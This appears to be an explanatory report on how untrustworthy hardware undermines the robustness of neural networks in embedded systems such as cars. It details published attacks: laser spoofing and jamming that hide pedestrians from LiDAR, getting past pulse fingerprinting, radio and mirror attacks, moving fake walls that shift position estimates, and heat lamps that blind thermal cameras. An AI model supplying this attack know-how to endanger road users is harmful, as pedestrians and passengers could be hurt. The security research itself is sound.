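# How untrustworthy hardware limits the security of AI in embedded systems

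## What a robustness result assumes about hardware

An embedded system is a computer built into a device to do a fixed job, such as steering a car or watching a door. Many embedded systems now run a neural network, which may detect pedestrians for a car or faces for a doorbell camera. The network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, millions of numbers adjusted during training until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how an attacker can mislead such networks by altering their input, and how to train networks that are harder to mislead. Nearly all of that research treats the network as a mathematical function, but the network runs on a physical device whose lens, memory cells, processor and motor can wear out, come under attack or differ from their specification. The rest of this report covers how far a well-built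 network can make up for these problems.

### One image, from lens to brake

Suppose a car with a driver-assistance camera is approaching a stopped lorry. The lens focuses light from the lorry onto an image sensor, a chip covered with light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. An image processor then corrects colour and noise and typically delivers three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. From this point on, these numbers are the only information the car has about the lorry.

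The numbers go into the main memory, usually a separate chip, which already holds the network's weights. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on neural-network chips, explains that the memory is separate because the weights and intermediate results do not fit on the processor. A set of wires called the bus carries the numbers and weights to the accelerator, which is a chip, or part of one, designed to run neural networks quickly and with little power. The accelerator multiplies pixels by weights, adds up the products and feeds the sums into the network's next layer, repeating this through many layers. Engineers call this use of a trained network inference. Training usually happens in a data centre and inference in the device itself (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Machine Learning Systems*).

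Most embedded accelerators save power by quantisation. During training, each weight is a floating-point number, the computer's version of scientific notation, often 32 bits long. Quantisation replaces it with a small integer and a shared scale factor. With a scale of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.3741 becomes 37. An 8-bit integer takes a quarter of the space and far less energy to multiply, but the conversion introduces a small rounding error in every weight.

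The network's last layer produces scores, in this case a high one for "vehicle". Ordinary software on a general-purpose processor combines the scores with the car's speed, calculates that the car should brake, and sends a message over the car's internal wiring to the brake controller. The brake is the actuator, the part that turns a number into a physical force.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles that run AI, divides such a system into four layers. The physical layer holds the cameras, brakes, power supply and low-level wiring. Above it are the system layer (operating system, drivers, message-passing software), the algorithm layer (perception, planning, control) and the cloud layer (maps, training data, over-the-air updates). Robustness research deals almost entirely with the algorithm layer, but failures do not stay in one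 layer. In one example from the survey, an attacker fires laser pulses into a sensor. Although every part after the sensor works as its designers intended, the perception software detects an obstacle that does not exist, the planner orders an emergency stop, and the brakes carry it out.

### The formal statement

Neural networks have a well-known weakness: someone who knows what to look for can often make a change to an image that no person would notice and that flips the network's answer. Adversarial robustness is the absence of this weakness within a stated limit. If x is the image, as a list of numbers, and f(x) is the label that the network gives it, the network is robust at x up to the limit e when

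f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d no larger than e.

The most common measure of a change's size is the largest change to any single number in the list. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. This lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models from the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them labelled 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% when an automated attack searched for the worst change within the limit.

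A score like 75.28% comes from trying attacks, so a better attack may lower it. A certificate is stronger because it proves, for one image, that no change within some radius can alter the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the ways to get a certificate with the least computation. If the network is built so that its scores can never change more than L times as much as the input does, then the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, divided by L times a small constant, is a safe radius. For ordinary straight-line distance the constant is √2, so a gap of 0.7 and an L of 1 give a radius of about 0.5. The paper cautions that a certificate shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so a network can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a valid certificate for it.

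### Three premises about hardware

The car does not compute f(x). What it does is closer to

A(E(M(w), S(scene))).

Here S is the sensor, which turns the scene into numbers; w stands for the weights that the developers tested, and M(w) for whatever the memory returns in their place; E is what the chip computes from the two; and A is what the actuator does with the result. Write f_w for the network with weights w, and x for the picture that an ideal camera would have delivered. To carry a robustness result over from the paper to the car, one has to assume that

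- the sensor's error stays within the limit: S(scene) = x + d, with d no larger than e;
- the memory returns the tested weights: M(w) = w;
- the chip evaluates the tested function: E(w, z) = f_w(z) for every input z.

If all three assumptions hold, then E(M(w), S(scene)) = f_w(x + d) = f_w(x), so the car gives the label that the tested network would have given the ideal picture. If any one of them fails, at least one of these equalities is no longer guaranteed. The network may well still give the right answer, but the robustness result is no longer a reason to expect it.

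The assumption about the sensor is stricter than it looks, because the guarantee has to cover ordinary noise as well as the attacker's changes. Shafique and colleagues write the attack condition with separate terms for the attacker's change and for noise from the physical environment, and they limit only the attacker's change, although the network receives the sum of both. If dirt, heat and poor light already shift a pixel by 3 steps, a guarantee of 8 steps covers an attacker who adds up to 5. An attacker who can write directly to the sensor's output also has no reason to stay within the limit, which researchers chose because people do not notice changes that small.

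The premise about memory raises a different problem. If the memory returns w′ instead of w, the car runs f_w′, a function that nobody tested. The limit e doesn't cover this case because it bounds only changes to pixels. Lee and colleagues point to experiments in which small changes to the weights altered a network's predictions as dramatically as small changes to the image did.

The chip premise is, strictly speaking, false on every computer that uses floating-point numbers, because such a computer rounds after each operation and the mathematical f does not. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for cases in which rounding overturns a certificate. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers at their standard limits, the search found none among the certified test images. Murray then altered one of the networks, which classifies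 handwritten digits, by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. The two changes cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave rounding errors comparable in size to the signal. The network's accuracy barely changed (98.33% against 98.40%) and the certification program still passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those Murray found a change within the limit that flipped the label.

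In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish the theoretical network from the deployed one, which depends on the weights and also on the precision, the order of additions and everything else about the machine. To show how much the two can differ, they hid the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in a digit classifier. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the 1 is lost to rounding, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They made the rest of the network depend on this result, and the same weights scored 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. None of the verification tools they tried detected the problem.

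Both experiments ran in software on small test images, not on embedded devices, and both used networks that someone had tampered with. The rounding gap therefore looks harmless in practice for an untampered network on a working chip, but someone who controls the weights can exploit it. Embedded chips may even have an advantage here. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends quantised networks as one way to avoid the problem, since integer arithmetic has no floating-point error. This works only if the developers certify the quantised network that the chip will run, not the floating-point original. Quantisation also doesn't protect against a chip with a fault or a hidden circuit.

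None of the three premises involves the actuator A, because a robustness result covers only the steps up to the label. Feng and colleagues describe devices that sit on the line to a motor and change its commands, so the car may not slow down even if the network recognises the lorry perfectly.

### Changing the scene and changing the measurement

The best-known attacks on driver assistance use stickers. An attacker puts a printed pattern on a stop sign, and the network fails to see the sign. The sticker changes the scene, and the camera reports the changed scene correctly. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models. One type of attack worked every time against one function of one car, but 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method had no effect. The original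 papers had reported success rates averaging 51.6%. Part of the explanation seems to be that the car remembers a detected sign until it has driven past, so a sticker must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign.

A different kind of attacker leaves the sign alone and feeds a false signal to the sensor. *Sensor Security* (2022) gives the example of a gauge that measures the air pressure in a room. An attacker can change the pressure in the room, or act on the gauge's diaphragm so that it reports a pressure the room does not have. The gauge responds to both in the same way. Encryption does not solve this problem, because it protects a reading only once it exists as a number. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out that sensor readings carry no proof of origin, and that false signals can also enter through the wires between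 the sensor and the processor.

This distinction determines what a better algorithm can fix. A person can still see the stop sign in an image of one with a sticker on it. The sticker may change its few pixels by far more than 8 steps, so an ordinary certificate does not cover it, but that is a shortcoming of the chosen limit, and better training can address it. Suppose instead that an attacker makes the sensor produce exactly the same numbers for an empty road as for a road with a pedestrian on it. Because the network gives only one answer for a given input, it will be wrong about one of the two roads however it is trained. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a second sensor, a map or earlier frames, and relying on any of these requires further assumptions about hardware.

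### Accidents, attackers and trusted parts

Engineers traditionally use "safety" for protection against random faults and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. Feng and colleagues note that the two overlap in machines that move, since a stray reflection and a hostile laser pulse can cause the same perception error and the same collision. The causes still need separate treatment, because a random fault can strike any of millions of weights, most of which may be harmless places for a fault, while an attacker looks for one where a fault does damage. Brau and colleagues make the same observation about images, where the small changes that fool a network take little computation to find but rarely occur by accident. Testing with random noise therefore provides evidence about safety but rather little about security.

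A second pair of words, "trusted" and "trustworthy", causes more confusion. *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020), the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's standard textbook, follows the US National Security Agency in calling a component trusted if its failure can break the system's security, and trustworthy if it will not fail. In Anderson's example, an agency employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. By this definition, the camera, memory and accelerator in a car are all trusted, whether or not anyone decided to trust them. NIST, the US standards institute, observes that people often assume hardware is secure, and challenges this assumption with a list of 98 scenarios in which a weakness in a chip leads to a security failure.

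How much of the hardware can be trusted depends on the attacker. Lee and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the mildest, the inside of the accelerator is sound and only the memory and the bus are exposed, which is enough to put the weights and the stored pixels at risk. In the second, more serious situation, the attacker can disturb the chip while it computes. In the worst, someone altered the circuit during its design or manufacture, so the chip never matched its specification.

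### What is different about embedded devices

Most of these weaknesses also exist in data centres, but servers are kept behind locked doors, while cars are parked on the street overnight and security cameras are mounted within reach of the people they monitor. The attacker may even be the device's owner, who has unlimited time and can take it apart.

Embedded devices also stay in use for many years. *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (S&P Global Mobility, 2025) puts the average age of cars and light trucks on American roads at 12.8 years. The average vehicle therefore dates from about 2012, before researchers had described adversarial examples in deep networks. Anderson estimates that a car model sold for seven years needs almost twenty years of software maintenance. A manufacturer can update software over the air but cannot replace an image sensor that way.

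Money and power are also limited, and Shafique and colleagues stress that small devices cannot spare much of either for protection. Running every inference twice and comparing the answers would roughly double the network's energy use. Usually, nobody can notice a wrong number either. The driver of the car in the example sees the road but not the camera's output, and a braking decision takes effect within a fraction of a second. According to Feng and colleagues, software that acts on the world differs from other software mainly because physical processes can amplify an error before anything corrects it.

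### In what sense hardware is a limit

An embedded AI cannot be secure without sound hardware, but not every part must be perfect. Several sensors can outvote a bad one if enough of the others are good, memory can carry spare bits that repair small errors, and a simple chip that the designer has reason to trust can check some of the work of a complicated one. Each method reduces the number of parts that must be sound, but some still must be, because the vote, the repair and the check also run on hardware. Better workmanship will not remove some weaknesses. Lee and colleagues trace many of these to properties of the technology itself, such as the way neighbouring memory cells disturb each other, so a designer can only guard against them.

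Sound hardware is also not sufficient. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 75.28% under attack got about one image in four wrong, and it would make the same errors on a flawless accelerator. Anderson mentions many systems that vendors advertised, or evaluators certified, as secure because the hardware was secure, but that broke badly once a particular application ran on them. Feng and colleagues describe a problem specific to AI. During secure boot, a device checks each piece of software before running it, starting from code and keys that nobody can change. A neural network's weights typically load after secure boot has finished. Unless someone has added a separate check for the weights, a device can start up as designed and then run a network that an attacker has altered.

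## Lasers that hide obstacles from a car's LiDAR

A LiDAR is a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Every fully self-driving vehicle with a permit for California's public roads carries at least one, according to *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025). For about a decade, researchers have been shining lasers into LiDARs to feed them false signals, which is called spoofing. This has caused errors far larger than any robustness result allows for.

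### Distance from an echo

The LiDAR sends out a short pulse of infrared light, waits for the echo from whatever the pulse hits, and calculates the distance as

d = ct/2,

where t is the time between pulse and echo and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means a distance of 0.3 × 100 / 2 = 15 metres. If the echo takes another 67 nanoseconds, the LiDAR puts the object about 10 metres further away, at 25 metres. The LiDAR repeats this measurement in tens of thousands of directions, usually ten to twenty times a second. Each full scan produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points that mark where the pulses seem to have hit something. A detection model, typically a neural network, then looks for clusters of points shaped like cars or people.

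The formula doesn't depend on where the light came from. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) explains that for each direction, the LiDAR records how the incoming light varies over time, takes the strongest peak as the echo, and discards the rest. A real echo is weak because most surfaces scatter light in all directions, whereas an attacker's laser can point straight at the sensor. If the false pulse is brighter, the LiDAR takes it as the echo and discards the real one.

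### Adding and removing points

An injection attack adds points to the cloud. To make a wall appear 15 metres ahead, the attacker has to send pulses that reach the LiDAR 100 nanoseconds after it fires in each direction the wall should cover. So the attacker needs to know exactly when the LiDAR is measuring and in which direction. Older models scan in a fixed pattern that an attacker can learn. Many newer ones vary their timing at random, which defeats this kind of injection.

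A removal attack needs less knowledge because the attacker doesn't have to match the LiDAR's timing. The attacker sends a rapid stream of pulses, so that nearly every measurement picks up a false pulse at a random moment. The LiDAR still reports points in the direction of a pedestrian, but their distances are random, so they no longer form a pedestrian-shaped cluster. Yoshida and colleagues call this jamming.

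In both cases the detection model works correctly on false data, and training it to tolerate small errors doesn't help much when the attack can move a point by tens of metres. Unlike a scan of an empty road, a jammed scan is full of noise. Software can't locate the pedestrian from the noise, but it may be able to detect that something is wrong.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Until recently, there was little evidence that these attacks would work on the road. Most experiments used a stationary LiDAR, the fastest target moved at about 5 km/h, and no attack worked from further than 15 metres. One reason is that a laser is hard to aim. At 100 metres, an error of one degree misses the target by 1.7 metres.

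*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2025) solves the aiming problem by tracking the LiDAR's own light. A working LiDAR shows up as a bright spot on an infrared camera. Software follows the spot from frame to frame, and a motor turns the lasers towards it. In indoor tests, an ordinary camera with a trained detector found a LiDAR 5 metres away but not one 10 metres away, while the infrared camera found three different models at up to 20 metres in at least 90% of tests. Outdoors, the system could follow a car from 110 metres away. It also lights up an area about 100 times as large as earlier equipment did, so it still works when its aim is slightly off.

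For the main test, the researchers rented a private road and mounted a Livox Horizon, a fairly recent LiDAR, on the roof of a car with a human driver. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane, and the lasers stood ten metres beyond the pedestrian. The attack began when the car was 100 metres from the pedestrian. The car made four runs at each of six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h. Detection software from the LiDAR's manufacturer processed the scans.

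During the attack at 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian in every measurement between 70 and 30 metres, and in 96% of measurements between 30 and 20 metres. Without an attack, it found the pedestrian every time between 40 and 10 metres. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective. The attack removed almost all of the pedestrian's LiDAR points, which was apparently necessary because the detector failed reliably only once about 95% of them were gone.

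The researchers measured the effect from 70 metres, where the car had reached full speed, to 20 metres, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h according to figures from the Queensland government. The pedestrian was almost continuously invisible over those 50 metres, which a car at that speed (16.7 metres per second) covers in 3.0 seconds. The braking distance leaves out reaction time. If the car's computer takes half a second to react, the car travels another 8 metres before it starts to brake, so a car that first detects someone at 20 metres cannot stop in time. Without braking, it would reach the pedestrian 1.2 seconds after detecting them.

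The 96% is the share of measurements, not of drives, in which the software missed the pedestrian. It pools the measurements taken between 30 and 20 metres over four drives. The car crosses those ten metres in 0.6 seconds, so at ten scans a second, four drives would produce about 24 scans, and 96% would mean that the software detected the pedestrian in one of them. The sample is small, though the results at the other speeds are similar (97% to 100% in the same ten metres).

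The 60 km/h test showed what the detection software missed, but no software was driving the car. In a separate test, the researchers let Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, control a small vehicle with an older LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-32c. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock-up the size of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the mock-up, at only 5 km/h to avoid damaging the test site. The researchers also injected a fake wall in front of the vehicle while it was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed still for as long as the attack continued. A collision at 60 km/h under software control is therefore an inference from the 60 km/h detection test and the 5 km/h driving test. It is a fairly strong inference, since nothing would prompt an Autoware vehicle to brake for an obstacle it does not detect.

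### Pulse fingerprinting

Some newer LiDARs use pulse fingerprinting to reject light from other sources. The LiDAR sends two pulses instead of one, with a gap between them that changes at random from one measurement to the next, and accepts an echo only if the gap matches. Manufacturers introduced the technique to keep LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but it also improves security.

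The check has to allow for small timing errors, so if the attacker sends pulses densely enough, two of them will have roughly the right gap by chance. Sato and colleagues model the chance of success as the LiDAR's timing tolerance divided by the interval between attack pulses, up to a maximum of 1. The defence still made the attack much harder, because a laser that fires so quickly overheats and its pulses become too weak to drown out the real echo. Against two fingerprinting LiDARs from Hesai, the AT128 and the XT32, the ordinary removal attack never erased more than about 20% of the points. The researchers got around the heat problem by firing only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. Indoors and at close range, this erased 100% of the targeted points on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32. A third fingerprinting LiDAR, the Livox Mid-360, had such a loose check that the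 ordinary attack was enough.

The researchers then repeated the 60 km/h test with the AT128. The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian in each test.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | AT128 with fingerprinting, no attack | AT128 with fingerprinting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
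| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

Beyond 40 metres, fingerprinting did not protect the pedestrian at all. Between 30 and 20 metres, the distance that matters most for braking, the paper reports that the attack succeeded 50% of the time. But the software missed the pedestrian about as often without an attack, so there is no sign that the attack had any effect at that range. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success rate to their own receiver, which often failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so did not trigger the lasers, and they expect better equipment to fix this. The two LiDARs also ran different detection software, and the AT128's performed poorly at close range even without interference. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much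 of the difference between the two LiDARs is due to fingerprinting.

A longer, more complicated fingerprint would be harder to match by accident, but every extra pulse adds laser power, and the total has to stay low enough not to injure people's eyes. Splitting the same power among more pulses shortens the distance at which the LiDAR can detect anything. Manufacturers can still make the gaps between pulses more random and the check stricter, as Sato and colleagues urge.

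The data that a LiDAR discards may offer a better defence. Yoshida and colleagues, some of whom work for Sony's chip division, point out that the real echo still reaches the sensor during jamming and appears in the full recording as a smaller peak. Modern LiDARs also measure several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pattern of pulses in all of these recordings, while the real echoes vary with the objects that reflected them. Subtracting the common pattern left some attack pulses in place and produced many false points, so the researchers trained a neural network on simulated recordings to mark the attack pulses. In tests on a real LiDAR under attack, the network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the car was stationary and 73% when it was moving.

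In this case a better algorithm does compensate for a sensor under attack, because the light still contained the information and only the LiDAR's processing had discarded it. But the algorithm needs the full recordings, which commercial LiDARs usually don't pass on to the car, so the manufacturer has to build in this access or run the algorithm inside the sensor. In the driving test, the algorithm still missed more than a quarter of the hidden vehicles.

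### Radio waves and mirrors

Fingerprinting only checks light, and a LiDAR also contains wires, which can act as antennas. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, aimed strong radio signals at five commercial LiDARs. They erased points on all five, though only some of the points on three. They shifted the measured distances on four models by up to 10 centimetres. Two models shut down and did not work again until someone restarted them. In further tests on an older model, the Velodyne VLP-16, the team injected more than 16,000 false points, compared with about 3,000 in the best laser attacks on the same sensor.

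Some of these effects came from the LiDAR's own safety features. A LiDAR monitors its temperature, voltage and motor speed, partly because a laser that stops moving could harm someone's eyes. The radio signal also disturbed these monitors. In the VLP-16, the reported temperature swung between −200 and 150 °C while the true temperature was about 40 °C, and the LiDAR responded to the apparent fault by discarding its measurements. Self-checks added to protect against random faults can therefore give an attacker a new way to turn the sensor off.

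The smaller distance errors did little harm. When Jin and colleagues added random errors of up to 10 centimetres to a standard set of driving scans, all five detection models they tested kept at least 92% of their normal score. Robustness research is useful for dealing with errors of this size, but much less so when points are missing.

Radio attacks need less careful aiming than laser attacks, since an antenna pointed 35 degrees to the side could still hide a car. But their range is short. The longest successful attack was from 5.5 metres, and shutting a LiDAR down required an antenna within half a metre. In tests with a car moving at less than 10 km/h, a following vehicle hid itself in 436 of 500 scans, and a roadside attacker within 4 metres succeeded in 167 of 200.

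Mirrors can fool a LiDAR without any electronics. When a LiDAR pulse hits a mirror, it bounces on to another object and returns by the same route. The LiDAR calculates the object's position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror. If the mirror is 5 metres away and a wall is 4 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR reports something solid at 9 metres in a direction where there may be nothing. A mirror can also hide an object by sending the pulses elsewhere. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used both effects in *Seeing is Deceiving*. One upright mirror made a traffic cone vanish from the scans of a parked car. An array of six mirror tiles, from a set of mirrors that cost about $60, created a phantom that the detection model classified as a vehicle with 74% confidence, and a car travelling at 8 km/h under Autoware's control stopped for it.

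Fingerprinting does not help here because the light comes from the LiDAR itself. The demonstration is weaker as an attack on a whole car, because the mirror that hid the cone had to stand in front of it and was itself an obstacle. A person would see the mirror, and Yahia and colleagues detected it with a thermal camera, where it appeared as a cool rectangle against the warm road.

### Losing track of the car's own position

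Cars also use LiDAR to work out where they are. The software compares each scan with the previous one, or with a stored map, and calculates how the car must have moved for the two to line up. Doing this while building a map is called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). False points can spoil the match, and a position error of only 0.29 metres is enough for a car to touch the lane markings on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway.

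In a 2025 experiment, Nagata and colleagues placed a laser beside the route of a small ground vehicle and shifted its estimated position by 2.8 to 8.4 metres, depending on the attack and the positioning software. The vehicle relied on LiDAR alone, and the attacks worked mainly in open places. Between buildings, the laser left enough walls visible on all sides for the software to locate the vehicle.

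*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) removed this restriction with a false wall that moves. The wall keeps sliding away, slowly enough that the software doesn't reject it as an error, and the position estimate shifts with it. A wall at a fixed distance has little effect after the first few scans. In simulations on a university campus, the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for a fixed wall. The team also tested the moving wall on a real LiDAR indoors and reports success rates of nearly 100%. Each of these rates comes from running the positioning software 100 times on recorded data with different random settings, not from 100 separate attacks.

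The same paper proposes a defence that uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, together with wheel sensors. Laser light does not affect any of these. The defence calculates the car's movement in both ways and combines the disagreement into one number,

D = w₁ × (error in direction) + w₂ × (error in speed),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ come from simulated attacks. If D exceeds a threshold, the car ignores the LiDAR position and relies on its inertial and wheel sensors until the attack ends. It then restarts the LiDAR software from the new position. In simulation, the method detected 97% of the attacks' effects, and 96% of its alarms were correct. Finding good weights for an unfamiliar route remains an unsolved problem. Inertial estimates also drift, so the car can use them to get past a roadside laser but not to drive across town.

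This defence works because the car has a second way to measure its own movement. It does not stop the removal attack in the previous experiments, because an inertial sensor cannot detect a pedestrian in the road. To detect a pedestrian hidden from the LiDAR, the car needs another sensor that measures its surroundings, such as a camera or radar.

Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that newer LiDARs with random timing or fingerprinting would probably block the moving wall. The group's next attack, described in *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), avoided these defences with a motorised mirror beside the route. The mirror turned back and forth so that the reflections moved from scan to scan. This produced position errors of up to 6.03 metres on the AT128, the fingerprinting LiDAR from the 60 km/h test.

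### How much of this applies on public roads

All of these results come from researchers' own experiments. None of the papers reports an attack on ordinary traffic, and none of the teams tested a commercial robotaxi. Sato and colleagues accept that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures, and Jin and colleagues make a similar point about the extra sensors and safety systems in commercial vehicles. The Autoware vehicle that hit the mock-up detected obstacles with a single LiDAR and a simple clustering method, so it poorly represents a car that also has radar and a dozen cameras.

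The laser attack needs a clear line of sight. The system built by Sato and colleagues can only turn from side to side, so it also needs a straight, flat road and an attacker who knows the LiDAR's height in advance. They argue that fast roads tend to be straight and flat anyway, and that adding vertical aiming would not be difficult. In their conference slides, they put the cost at $2,300 for the device and about $10,000 for laboratory instruments, and concede that building it takes considerable engineering effort. Someone who only wants to cause a crash has cheaper options, such as throwing a rock. A laser is more attractive to someone who wants the technology to look unsafe, because the light is invisible and the car seems to have made the mistake.

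These objections make an attack on a robotaxi less likely, but it might still succeed. Extra LiDARs may not help much. According to Sato and colleagues, only one LiDAR usually covers any given area, because overlapping beams interfere with each other. Cameras and radar should help more, but how much depends on how the car's software handles conflicting sensor data, which outsiders can't test. Before publishing, the team informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies. One car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate the impact.

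The simplest protection against removal attacks, which Sato and colleagues recommend, is for the car to slow down when it recognises the attack's characteristic noise. The car doesn't need to know what is behind the noise. But this lets anyone with a suitable laser stop the car, and a sudden stop is dangerous. In a simulation by Yahia and colleagues, a car braked for a phantom at a junction and the car behind ran into it.

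## Cameras misled through their own image processing

Before a camera passes an image to a neural network, it evens out differences between its pixels, adjusts the contrast, steadies the image and often merges several exposures into one. Each step relies on an assumption about the scene, for instance that the light stays constant for a twentieth of a second. An attacker who violates such an assumption can make the camera distort the image, even though the light sensor, the processing and the network all work as designed.

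Image stabilisers were an early example. A stabiliser reads a small motion sensor and shifts the picture to cancel out shaking. In the 2021 Poltergeist attack, Ji and colleagues used sound to trigger this correction when there was no shaking, which blurred the image and made objects harder to detect. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites the attack as a forerunner of its own work on thermal cameras, which found three similar weaknesses.

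### How a heat lamp makes a pedestrian fade

Thermal cameras measure the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they can pick out a person in darkness or fog. Several self-driving vehicle companies, including Zoox and Nuro, use them. The sensor distinguishes about 16,000 or 65,000 levels of heat, depending on the model, but the neural network usually receives a picture with only 256 shades of grey. A step called equalisation assigns the heat levels to these shades.

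The simplest way to turn heat readings into an image is a linear scale, with black for the coldest point, white for the hottest and everything else in proportion. But one very hot object then leaves few shades for everything else, so many car cameras use plateau equalisation instead. The camera counts how many pixels have each heat level, cuts off any count above a set limit (the plateau) and redistributes the excess, which stops a large uniform background from dominating the picture. If no count reaches the limit, there is nothing to redistribute, and according to Bhupathiraju and colleagues the camera then behaves as if it had a linear scale. This can happen without an attacker, and at a limit of 2,500 it would apply to 19%, 35% and 61% of the images in three public collections.

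In this state, a pixel with heat level I gets the shade

a × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min) × 255,

where I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest levels in the whole picture and a is a constant, about 0.83 for one of the cameras. Suppose, for simplicity, that heat levels are proportional to temperature. The scene ranges from 10 to 40 °C, the road is at 28 °C and a pedestrian is at 34 °C. The pedestrian gets shade 169 and the road 127, a clear difference of 42. If someone adds a lamp at 240 °C, the pedestrian drops to 22 and the road to 17. The pedestrian is still in the picture, but only about 5 shades brighter than the road.

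The lamp can be anywhere in view, because I_max applies to the whole picture. The experiment used a $20 ceramic heat lamp sold for reptile tanks, which gives off no visible light. At 2 metres from the camera, the lamp reduced a pedestrian's brightness in the image by 91%, and at 20 metres by 50%, wherever the pedestrian stood.

To measure how the lamp affects detection, the team added its effect to a standard set of thermal driving images and ran three detection models on them. They scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the pedestrians with fewer false detections. They report a fall of 50% for pedestrians, but the models started from very different levels. The best model fell from 0.73 and the other two from 0.35 and 0.30, all to below 0.1.

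Adding an ordinary colour camera was of limited help. Two models that combine colour and thermal images lost 45%, even though the colour images were unchanged. One model's pedestrian score fell by 0.80 from at least 0.94, and the other's fell by 0.31. Pedestrians normally stand out more in thermal images, so the models had presumably learned to rely on those. Aaryan and Zhou (2026) warn in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* that a system which trusts the thermal camera whenever the colour image is dark lets a false thermal image control the result.

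### Heat that the camera treats as its own error

The second weakness is in non-uniformity correction. The pixels of a thermal sensor drift apart as the temperature changes, so a uniform wall would gradually look blotchy. Every few minutes, the camera calculates an offset for each pixel and subtracts it from all images until the next calibration. Some cameras close a shutter during calibration to get a uniform view. Car cameras usually can't interrupt their video, so they average recent images instead, assuming that a moving scene averages out and leaves only the drift.

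A hot object that stays in one part of the view breaks this assumption. The cameras in the study behaved as if they used a running average,

new estimate = w × latest image + (1 − w) × old estimate,

with w at about 0.2 for one model. After ten updates, the old estimate has a weight of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the hot object accounts for the rest. The camera goes on subtracting this heat after the object has gone, which leaves a dark patch in the object's shape. When the researchers gave the lamp a human outline, the detection models reported a pedestrian, in some tests minutes later.

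The team tested both weaknesses with three commercial cameras on a car travelling at 40 km/h. The ranges in the table cover the three detection models.

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 91.8% |
| XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 83.6% |

These detection failures occurred on collected images, and the models did not control the car. In a related test with a pedestrian crossing the road, the researchers set the Boson's plateau limit high enough to put it into the vulnerable state. Its failure rate was 100%, but the test did not measure how often a camera in traffic would be in that state. To produce the false pedestrians, the lamp first had to be half a metre from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the Boson, so someone would have to hold it very close to a waiting car. Larger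 hot surfaces, such as a lorry's exhaust, might have the same effect accidentally and from further away.

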